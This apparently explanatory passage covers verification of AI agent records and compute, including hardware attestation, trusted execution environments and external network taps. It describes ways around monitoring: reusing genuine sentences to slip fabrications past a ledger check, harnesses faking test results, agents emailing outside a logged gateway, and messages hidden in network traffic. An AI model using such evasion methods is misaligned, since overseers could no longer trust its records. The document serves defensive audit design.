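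Harnesses also lose events without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call (such as a request to run a command) per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had this kind of gap or a similar one. Those records contained nothing false, but also no sign that anything was missing.

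Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers can notice when a record has been altered. They took 115 records and made one change to each by deleting, rewriting or inserting a message. They refined the changes until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copy even with the original beside it. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then read single copies and judged whether each was altered.

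| Reader | Share of altered copies flagged | Share of clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three per copy) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged records readily, whether or not they had been altered. Claude was no better at spotting larger changes than smaller ones. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked outright whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so it rejected faithful records more often than incomplete ones.

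The same models were good at ordinary questions about a run. With the record, they named the fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that had some backing beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A record that is very useful for finding a bug can therefore still be poor evidence in a dispute.

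### The outside ledger

The second record in these experiments was a ledger that the harness could neither edit nor avoid. A harness has to call the model, so a proxy between the two logged every request and reply. It also has to act on a computer, so a separate process logged each program that started and each file that changed. A script then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. The harness had omitted any message that appeared only in the ledger, and had invented or rewritten any message that appeared only in its own record.

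The comparison detected all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check. The most convincing test was on 84 new runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for the comparison before any of those records existed. In that test, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 insertions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It did report missing messages in 15 of them, but SWE-agent really had dropped those messages. A check that never reported anything would also raise no false alarms, so the researchers also compared clean records with the ledgers of other runs, and the comparison flagged every mismatched pair.

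An earlier test shows why it mattered that the rules came first. The comparison flagged 109 of 115 altered records from a different set of runs. But a harness legitimately adds some text of its own, which the rules have to exempt. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the comparison also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Exemptions they wrote after reading the records reduced that to one. An auditor working with an unfamiliar harness should probably expect a false alarm rate closer to 37 in 115 at first.

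Dai and colleagues also tried to beat the design by giving a model the rules and the ledger and asking it to insert a fabrication that the check would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text. It succeeded in all 35 attempts in which it repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A one-line change that lets each ledger entry support only one sentence stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

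A harder case arises if the harness deceives the model as well. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness change any failing test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic then contained the same false line as the record, so comparing them did not reveal the change. The other half of the ledger had logged the test program's exit code, a number that reports success or failure. This exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, and flagged none of the 14 controls.

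The output of an agent's last action never goes back to the model, so if the harness rewrites that output, the ledger has only an exit code to compare it with. The check also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, since there is no independent record of them. The experiments involved five harnesses, one operator, and tasks of at most seven minutes each.

### One claim about email, with three writers

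The ledger in *Hearsay* recorded nearly everything, but most auditors will have to piece a case together from logs that different teams kept for their own purposes, as they would at Zhao's imaginary firm. The firm claims that whenever its agent emailed an attachment to an outsider in March, the email fell within a grant that a person had already approved. The grant has to name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

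Three systems keep relevant records. The agent writes its own signed, hash-chained log. An authorisation server logs each grant, and the firm's identity team supplies that log. A mail gateway run by the IT department logs each delivery and computes each attachment's hash itself. Zhao considers five states of the evidence.

| State | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email any domain and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't record emails |
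| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server logged a person's approval three seconds before sending | This email complied |
| C | For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For a third, the agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | Undecidable for this email |
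| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway logged four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state C, the verdict is that the email broke the policy, which requires a grant from the server. The agent's own interface recorded the click on "confirm", so the record is just the agent's report of its own approval. A person may well have clicked "confirm" and intended to send the email, and the verdict doesn't rule that out.

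The second writer makes the most difference in State E. The agent's log passes every cryptographic check, and without the gateway nobody would know about the fourth email. The auditor still can't call it a violation by the agent, because the agent may have sent it by a route that skips its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway logged the account but not which program connected. Logging the program too would make the question easy to settle next time.

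Even if the email in state C had never existed, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant before the records supported the claim that the month was clean.

### Collusion and bypass

Somebody controls the gateway's log too. The IT department might delete a line as a favour to the agent's team, or the agent might send its email without going through the gateway. If the auditor then asks for a third log to check the gateway's, the regress seems to start again.

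The regress argument depends on one party being able to falsify every record. A second record-keeper replaces the regress with the easier problem of collusion, because the operator then needs an accomplice. How much protection this gives depends on whom the verifier suspects. All three record-keepers in Zhao's example work for the same firm, which is fine if the doubt is about the team that runs the agent, but not if a customer doubts the firm. The ledger in *Hearsay* has the same weakness, since it depends on the honesty of whoever runs it. Dai and colleagues accept that only a copy held elsewhere can reveal that an operator has rewritten the ledger. For the GPT-5.5 runs, they found that the model's provider had stored all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte.

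A model provider is therefore a good witness to what its customers' agents did. But if a customer suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper model, the provider can't be the second record-keeper, because it is then the operator.

Bypass is more serious, since an honest second writer can't record what it never sees. The usual reply is to put the second writer at a point every relevant action has to pass. Such points exist. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the logging proxy was the harness's only way onto the network, and no attempt to connect by another route succeeded. A firm can block outgoing mail that doesn't go through its gateway. Browsers do something similar when they reject certificates without timestamps. In each case, somebody else controls something the actor needs, such as a network connection or a browser's acceptance, and withholds it from anyone who avoids the log. Zhao suggests that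 the gateway also check for a grant before it delivers each email, which would prevent the violation in state C.

The recipient of an action is another natural witness, because an agent can't interact with a service without that service being present. This makes the signed receipts in *Notarized Agents* appealing, but they can cover only actions that have a recipient willing to issue them.

Inside a company, the gateway that agents are supposed to pass through often covers less than it appears to. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* observes that anyone who can call an API can create an agent, and that a control point cannot detect an agent that never connects to it. The gateway's log may be complete for the agents the firm knows about and still contain nothing from one that an employee set up with a personal email account.

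For the 10,000 chips there may be no such point. A training run can use data already in the building and leave the finished weights there, so there is no recipient to sign a receipt. If the operator runs its own model, no outside provider keeps a copy of the calls. A proxy that logged requests to the approved model would record nothing from the 100 hidden chips, because they would never need to use it. The verifier could try to watch the cables that enter and leave the data centre, but traffic between chips doesn't have to pass through them.

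Rivalry between states makes collusion less of a worry, because a rival's inspector is among the operator's least likely accomplices. It also makes access harder, because the operator won't let that inspector read its workloads. A second record-keeper for the data centre would have to work inside the operator's building, next to the computation or within the chip, and withhold most of what it observed.

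## The case for a root of trust in hardware

Chip makers already sell something close to the second record-keeper that the 10,000-chip data centre would need. Many recent processors contain a small component that hashes software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key that the machine's owner cannot read. Engineers call this component a root of trust because every later check depends on it working and none of them tests it.

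Advocates of this approach reject premise 3 of the regress argument, that the operator controls whatever writes the first record. The operator owns the chip and decides which programs it runs, but the manufacturer fixed how the signing component behaves before the chip left the factory.

### A key that the owner can't use

The process starts with a unique private key that NVIDIA burns into fuses inside every H100 GPU during production, according to Edgeless Systems, which makes software for this kind of hardware. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation. NVIDIA's certificate authority then issues a certificate for the matching public key, much as a web authority vouches that a key belongs to a domain. Intel and AMD do roughly the same for their CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the rest of a server.

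Several certificates usually link the vendor to the individual device. NVIDIA says that for its network switches, a central root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies an authority for the manufacturing facility, which certifies the device. Anyone with the root's public key can follow the certificates to a specific device. Without these certificates, as Gloria Z points out, a valid signature shows only that some key signed the data.

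An ordinary signing key would be no use here, because the operator could sign anything with it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, set out a common design for attestation in 2023 in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). The document explains that in many cases even a device's owner must be unable to extract or modify its keys, since an owner who could do so could forge evidence. This often applies to mobile phone owners.

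### Measured boot

The key makes a report hard to forge, but the report also has to be accurate. Its content comes from a procedure called measured boot. When a server powers up, it runs a series of programs, each of which loads the next. Code in read-only memory (ROM) runs first, then firmware, a bootloader, the operating system's kernel, and finally applications such as the program that runs an AI model. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it, and this hash is the measurement.

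The timing matters. By the time a modified program takes control of the machine, the program before it has already recorded its hash. The modified program must also be unable to change that record afterwards, which is why many servers store the measurements in a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't write a value of its choice into the TPM's registers. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register by a fixed rule:

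new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement later because the hash runs in one direction only. The earlier toy hash shows how this works. It adds two numbers, multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the approved firmware, bootloader and kernel have measurements of 4, 6 and 9.

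- Firmware: (0 + 4) × 7 = 28.
- Bootloader: (28 + 6) × 7 = 238, which leaves 38.
- Kernel: (38 + 9) × 7 = 329, which leaves 29.

If the operator swaps in a kernel with a measurement of 8, the register ends at 22. Loading the approved programs in the wrong order also gives a wrong value, which is 55 if the kernel comes before the bootloader. Once the modified kernel is running, it can submit further measurements, but it would need one that takes the register from 22 back to 29. That measurement is 25 in the toy scheme, but with a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find one that works. Restarting the machine resets the register, but it also restarts the measuring from the beginning.

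Measured boot records which firmware version loaded so that an outsider can check it. It often comes with secure boot, which blocks firmware the vendor hasn't approved. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that these GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that the hardware prevents any change to the firmware until the next reset.

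Nothing measures the code in ROM, because nothing runs before it. Components in this position produce no evidence about themselves, and somebody else has to vouch for them. Birkholz and colleagues call most of these components "roots of trust". They also note that a TPM doesn't inspect software itself. Another component has to send it the measurements, so the verifier has to trust both the earliest measuring code and the chip that stores the results.

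The chain of records therefore ends at a short piece of permanent code and a key, roughly where the arguments about undecidable programs suggested stopping. The manufacturer vouches for both, and whether anyone can check the manufacturer is a separate problem.

### Quotes, nonces and appraisal

A remote verifier can't read the registers directly, so it sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The security chip signs the register values together with the nonce, producing an attestation quote. If the signature is valid and the nonce matches, the chip must have signed after the verifier chose the nonce, so an operator can't reuse an old quote from when the server was running approved software.

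Birkholz and colleagues list two alternatives to a nonce. One is a signed timestamp, which requires a clock that the operator can't adjust, and many TEEs don't have one. The other is an identifier that a third party periodically sends to everyone. All three methods show when the quote was signed, but not necessarily when the measurements were taken. A server that booted three weeks ago can return a fresh quote containing three-week-old measurements.

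Somebody then has to decide whether the values in the quote are good. RFC 9334 divides this work among several roles and calls the software that checks the quote the "Verifier". It is easier to call this software the appraiser, because "verifier" would ordinarily mean the customer or regulator who wants the answer.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | When a regulator checks a company's server |
|---|---|---|
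| Attester | Produces the quote | The server and its security hardware |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its key | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The chip maker for firmware, and the publisher of the approved software for the rest |
| Verifier (the appraiser) | Compares the quote with the expected values under a stated policy | A program run by the regulator or an independent service |
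| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The regulator |

NVIDIA runs an appraiser for its own GPUs. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and NVIDIA, the appraiser receives a GPU's quote and fetches the expected measurements from a database. It checks the signatures on both and whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the measurements in the quote with the expected ones and returns a signed verdict.

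In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the operator takes its quote to an appraiser and shows the signed verdict to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the verifier receives the quote and forwards it to an appraiser. A suspicious verifier will usually prefer the background-check model because it can then choose the appraiser.

RFC 9334 also allows the verifier to require a quote from the appraiser's machine before trusting the appraiser's verdicts. This check could restart the upward regress, but the verifier can easily end it by running the appraiser on its own computer. The quote is a short file, and anyone with the vendor's public key and the expected values can check it as often as they like.

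### Protecting a program while it runs

A quote from an ordinary server describes the software loaded at startup. An hour later, the operator's administrators could still access the machine's memory, read a customer's data and alter the program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this.

Cloud servers normally run many virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The program that manages them, called the hypervisor, can usually read all their memory. Gloria Z explains that with memory encryption, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory to each virtual machine and can detect which parts a program uses and when, but it can read the data only in encrypted form.

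Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, had little memory, and needed specially written software. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Most existing software can run in these confidential virtual machines without being rewritten, and cloud companies including Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent them out.

Protecting the CPU is not enough for AI, because most of the computation takes place on GPUs with their own memory. The H100 was the first GPU to offer the same kind of protection, and NVIDIA released the software for it in July 2023. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how this protection is set up. The GPU checks and measures its firmware as it boots. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU then agree on a secret key and encrypt everything that passes between the CPU and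 the GPU. Programs may use the GPU only after attestation has succeeded.

By default, the GPU can't access the virtual machine's protected memory, so each side leaves encrypted data in a shared area, called a bounce buffer, for the other to collect. Both sides also count the messages, so if an attacker records one and resends it, the counts no longer match and decryption fails. The newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the connection directly when the CPU supports it, which removes the extra copying.

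The verifier now has two chips to ask about, made by two companies. Intel (2026) warns that a GPU's quote is not enough by itself, because the TEE on the CPU manages the data and computations that go to the GPU. Its attestation service joins the two in one procedure:

1. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects a quote from the CPU and another from each GPU.
2. Intel's service appraises the CPU's quote itself and forwards the GPU quotes to NVIDIA's service.
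3. NVIDIA's service returns a signed verdict on the GPUs.
4. Intel's service checks NVIDIA's signature and embeds the verdict in a token that it signs.

In Intel's sample token, each GPU's entry gives the chip type, the driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off, and whether the nonce matched. The entry doesn't identify an AI model, so that information has to come from the virtual machine. Gloria Z gives the example of Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services. Tinfoil's launch measurement covers a configuration file and a small boot program, which enforces the file's requirements, fetches the GPU quotes and adds the outcome to the signed report. If such a file listed the hash of the approved model, the boot program could refuse to load any other.

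### How hardware changes the witness

Sokolov objected that an agent's log is evidence supplied by the party under suspicion. Hardware attestation is supposed to provide independent evidence, since the operator can neither write the measurement nor use the key. Sokolov compares the log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and the attestation quote to a flight recorder. Investigators can believe the recorder without relying on the crew's honesty, because its manufacturer sealed it and somebody other than the airline opens it.

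Zhao's lemma makes the argument more exact. A server that loads the approved model and one that loads a cheaper model can produce identical logs, so an auditor can't tell from the logs which model ran. If the boot process measures the model, however, the two servers produce different quotes, and a rule based on the quotes can tell them apart. The chip then provides a second record that the audited party can't edit, as the mail gateway did for the firm's emails.

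Hardware attestation works only while the key stays secret and the measurement covers everything relevant. It also establishes less than most operators claim. A valid quote shows only that a particular machine loaded particular software, and a machine that never sends a quote provides no evidence about what it loaded.

Advocates also point out that a quote contains hashes, so the verifier can learn which program handled a conversation without reading the conversation. Gloria Z argues that the supposed conflict between privacy and oversight is therefore partly false. For example, a program inside a TEE could pass every prompt through a safety filter and publish only totals, and outsiders could check the program instead of the prompts. The main cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, can show that a given model produced an output without revealing the model, but it slows inference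 by several orders of magnitude.

Attestation can also control what runs, if someone other than the operator holds something the operator needs, such as a decryption key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a company can rent out its model without letting the customer's administrators copy it. The company encrypts the model's weights and leaves the key with a program called a key broker. When a server wants to run the model, it sends a quote, and the broker releases the key only if the appraisal succeeds. A server with modified software can't decrypt the weights.

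Withholding the key to a model's weights until the hardware passes attestation stops operators that depend on someone else's model from bypassing the check. Certificate Transparency became effective in the same way, because browsers reject certificates that lack a log's timestamp. The method doesn't work on a state or company that trained its own model, since it already has the weights and nobody can withhold the key from it.

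### Binding an agent's record to a quote

A quote describes software but doesn't record what an agent did with it or who gave permission. An agent's log records those things but can't verify the software that wrote it. Sokolov proposes tying the two together. When the agent finishes an action, its software hashes the record of the outcome and combines the hash with a nonce from the appraiser. The security chip includes the combination in the data it signs, so nobody can later attach a different outcome to the same quote.

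Sokolov tried this in four cases on a single workstation with an emulated TPM, a program that imitates the security chip. A simulated boot filled four registers, the last with a made-up hash standing in for the AI model. A simple appraiser checked the signature and nonce and compared the registers with a known good state.

| Case | What Sokolov did | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | Requested a quote with a fresh nonce | Attested | The signature is valid and the registers match |
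| Swapped model | Put a different hash into the model's register | Contested | The signature is valid, but the register has the wrong value |
| Replayed quote | Answered a new nonce with the quote from the first case | Expired | The old quote contains the old nonce |
| Forged outcome | Kept the quote from the first case but changed the agent's record | Rejected | The hash of the new record doesn't match the one in the quote |

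Only the register, not an ordinary log, can show that the model was swapped. Sokolov therefore proposes a verdict based on two tests, and an action can pass either one and fail the other. The first uses the log to check whether someone authorised the action. The second uses the quote to check whether the machine was in the state the operator claimed.

The experiment used an emulated TPM, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. A software-only TPM keeps its keys where the computer's owner can get at them, so the operator could have forged any quote. Sokolov says the results demonstrate the protocol and provide no guarantee about real hardware. The agent's record was also synthetic, and no actual model file was hashed. All four verdicts follow from how hashes and signatures work, so any others would have been surprising. Sokolov doesn't claim a new mechanism, since programs for Intel's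 SGX have long bound their outputs to quotes in this way. The useful part is the method for combining an agent's record with a quote.

The nonce makes the recipe difficult to use, because an agent may act thousands of times a day and a fresh nonce for each action would keep the appraiser constantly involved. Sokolov allows a looser rule, under which a quote stays valid for a set period, but the operator could then change something during that period without the appraiser noticing.

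Language models usually generate text partly at random. The binding still works, because it covers the output that the model produced. But a third party who runs the same model on the same input may get a different answer, and so can't confirm the output independently. To make an exact rerun possible, the operator would also have to record the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator, and fix the numerical software, because parallel chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

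### An audit inside a TEE

Attestation could also let customers check whether the model answering them is the one that passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this that assumes none of the parties trust each other. The provider won't hand over the model's weights, the auditor won't reveal the test questions in case the provider prepares the model for them, and a third party owns the computer.

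The system has three steps:

1. *Preparation.* If the model is too large for the audit, a TEE makes a smaller version by storing each weight with fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation. It then signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. This step is optional.
2. *Audit.* A new TEE creates an encryption key and publishes a quote that covers the key. The provider and the auditor each check the quote, then send in the model and the tests in encrypted form. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that links the model, the tests and the score.
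3. *Use.* Another TEE loads the model and shuts down if its hash differs from the audited one. It returns each answer with a signed statement linking the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

The published statements go into a public log that witnesses can watch. A customer wouldn't need the fingerprinting tests that researchers used on resellers, because every answer would come with evidence of which model produced it. If an audited model gave a dangerous answer, the customer could take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

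Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype using Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, with its weights cut to 4 bits each. They ran it in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE, which required a CPU. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (real user messages, some of them attempts to provoke harmful replies). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model without an enclave, once on the same number of processor cores and once on a machine of the same price, and ran the model at 16 bits on an ordinary GPU.

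| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, same price (8 cores) | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the CPU held constant, the enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because an enclave takes only some of a machine's cores, so the user has to rent a bigger machine. The security features added very little to the cost, slowing the model by about 10%.

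The paper's headline figure is that the audit costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but this compares the GPU with a plain CPU. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Both multiples are high mostly because CPUs are poorly suited to this work. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production system on GPUs with their own TEEs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

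The signed statement from the preparation step proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike, and better hardware won't change that. In the prototype, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, partly because of the lost precision and partly because the two runs had different context sizes. An audit of the small version is therefore only approximate evidence about the large one.

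Everyone in the scheme also has to trust the maker of the TEE. In the prototype, Amazon made the TEE and owned the servers. This is acceptable if the dispute is between a model provider and an auditor, but it wouldn't help someone who doubted Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the result from a maker it trusts. But every extra TEE holds a copy of the secret model and tests, and a flaw in any TEE could leak both.

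### Private inference services and TRACE

Several companies already offer attestation to the public, mainly to sell privacy. Gloria Z describes services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that run AI models in confidential virtual machines to show that the companies can't read what users send. Encryption alone can't show this, since the program that decrypts a message might forward it to anyone. Users also need attestation to know which program is running.

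The user's app requests a quote from the server, appraises it, and then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The quote is of little use unless outsiders can find out what the measured software does, so the companies publish source code or logs of every release, or provide other means of inspection. A public log of releases also makes it harder to target one user by sending their messages to a server running a version of the software that leaks them.

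An auditor could request the same attestation quotes as a phone does. Gloria Z hopes treaty verification could be built on products that companies already have a commercial reason to improve. This is probably the best practical argument for hardware attestation, because few firms would develop such systems just to satisfy an inspector. But these services meet a different need from a treaty's. A user wants to know about the server that handles her own messages and doesn't care what the company's other servers are doing.

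Chip makers are also backing a common format for agents' records. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, began governing the TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) specification. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. TRACE takes its roles from RFC 9334 and its token format from a related standard, and adds a draft standard for entering records in a public ledger.

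A TRACE record links the environment an agent ran in, the software, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. This is close to what Sokolov proposed, but built on real hardware. Developers downloaded the reference library nearly 135,000 times in the ten weeks after its introduction in June 2026, but download counts include automated installations and are a poor measure of how many firms use a library.

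OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that if enough organisations use TRACE, they will be able to limit what agents may do and prove what the agents did. The hardware alone does not provide that proof. The chip attests to which software was loaded, but that software produces the list of tools an agent used. The list is reliable only if the software is, so someone still has to read the code and confirm that it records every tool call.

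### Which chips and models attestation covers

Attestation for AI chips has so far developed mainly around NVIDIA's products, and its coverage has grown with each hardware generation. Gloria Z notes that Google and Apple's designs also mention TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Connection between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One GPU, or eight in certain air-cooled servers | Unencrypted |
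| Blackwell (B100, B200) | Eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

The details for Hopper and Blackwell come from Nertney and Mandakolathur. NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin extends its confidential computing across the whole rack and that the rack is in full production. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists cloud companies that are adopting the technology, including Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave.

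The group's total memory limits the size of the model it can run. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which is too little, but eight B200s have roughly 1,400 GB, which is enough to run the model with some room to spare. A Vera Rubin rack has around 20,000 GB. Attested hardware can therefore hold very large models for inference, but training the most capable models takes thousands of GPUs, far more than one rack contains.

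A verifier would have to combine many quotes to cover a whole data centre. Intel accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, so the 10,000 chips would need at least 1,250 requests, or about 139 if each request could cover a full Vera Rubin rack. A computer could handle either number. RFC 9334 describes how to combine evidence from many parts, using the example of a large network router. Each module produces its own evidence, and a lead module collects it, adds a description of the router's layout, and sends everything to the appraiser. For a treaty, the layout description would be the important part because it includes the reported number of chips.

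Attestation products are also better at describing software than at counting computation. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that an H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but engineers designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Full confidential mode produces the best evidence about the software, but NVIDIA switches off the performance counters in that mode because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. This hides the most direct evidence of how much work the chip did. Ansari says tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs research. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough.

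Governments have made little use of any of this. In the same paper, Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies to report their own computing use, with no independent technical check. A second survey, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), examines 20 ways of governing AI models in use. The technical foundations for fifteen are already in commercial production. Ansari rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and such a state would also have physical possession of the chips.

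## The case for measuring computation from outside the chip

A verifier may not want to rely on any self-reports from a rival state's 10,000 chips. Some researchers want the verifier to measure the chips' effects on their surroundings instead. Computation draws current, takes time, fills memory and sends data along cables, and the verifier's own instruments can record all of these. Supporters of this approach therefore reject premise 1 of the regress argument, that the verifier was not present at the event.

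*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers that May, makes the usual argument that evidence from trusted hardware inside a state's own data centre is probably not enough by itself if the state has large resources, and that outside measurement is likely to resist some kinds of manipulation better. For example, the operator's software reads the chips' own power and usage counters, so it could replay old readings from an approved job while a hidden one runs.

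### Taps on the cables

In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed design of this kind as a working draft, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It assumes the hardest case, in which the operator and the verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world. The system has to be retrofitted to existing data centres within weeks or months, and should ideally cost less than 1% of what the hardware it monitors costs. It also has to work without any digital chip that both sides trust. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections, and Cankaya writes that they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

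The design begins with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Each tap sits on the link that connects a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips, to the outside world. It hashes the traffic in small batches and sends out only the hashes. Nobody can reprogram it, and it does not interpret what it hashes, so it handles a customer's question and a software update the same way.

The verifier supplies the tap, so the operator will worry that it leaks secrets, while the verifier will worry that the operator alters the hashes on their way out. Both worries can be addressed with passive optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that send the same light down two paths and that either side can inspect under a microscope. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the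 tap sent nothing else. The operator's equipment also converts the signal to electricity and back to remove any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light. A second splitter then returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the hashes came through unchanged.

The operator could also hide messages in the pod's ordinary traffic, for instance in the headers of data packets. Another device, called an active warden, scrubs the headers and timing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that combines the tap and the warden. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can choose them. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet built a warden with its logic fixed in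 hardware, as a treaty would probably require. The most advanced warden so far ran on a reprogrammed network switch.

### From commitments to a verdict

The hashes serve as commitments to whatever crossed the cable. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job. The verifier can then issue a challenge at any later time:

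1. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a link that physically carries data in one direction only.
2. The operator supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the manifest entries, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three separate computers check the hashes and rerun the job. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
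4. Software checks whether the job complied with the rules, for example whether it was inference on an approved model.
5. The computers compare verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

All of this happens in a guarded room with no network connection inside the operator's data centre, so confidential data never leaves the building. The result can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent in CIVET, a system that analysed radiation readings from warheads and gave inspectors only a yes-or-no answer.

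The three computers should come from different suppliers and share little code, so that one flaw does not affect them all. They also need to be simple, because simple machines are easier to secure. But rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which nobody in this setting trusts. In Cankaya's solution, a simple computer gives the powerful one the job's inputs but withholds the output that the operator claimed. A compromised chip can't copy an answer it hasn't seen, so it has to run the job. The simple computer then compares the two outputs.

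If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. A dishonest computer could still send the verifier one bit of information by disagreeing on purpose, so the two sides have to agree in advance on how many such disagreements they will tolerate.

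Capturing evidence separately from evaluating it also lets the verifier re-examine old hashes with better software, so a cheater has to anticipate methods that don't exist yet.

### Rerunning a computation that varies

Rerunning a job is a useful test only if an honest job gives the same answer twice, and AI models often don't, partly because of rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. On a GPU, the order of the additions can depend on how many requests the chip processes together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that changing one token (a word or part of a word) changes every later token.

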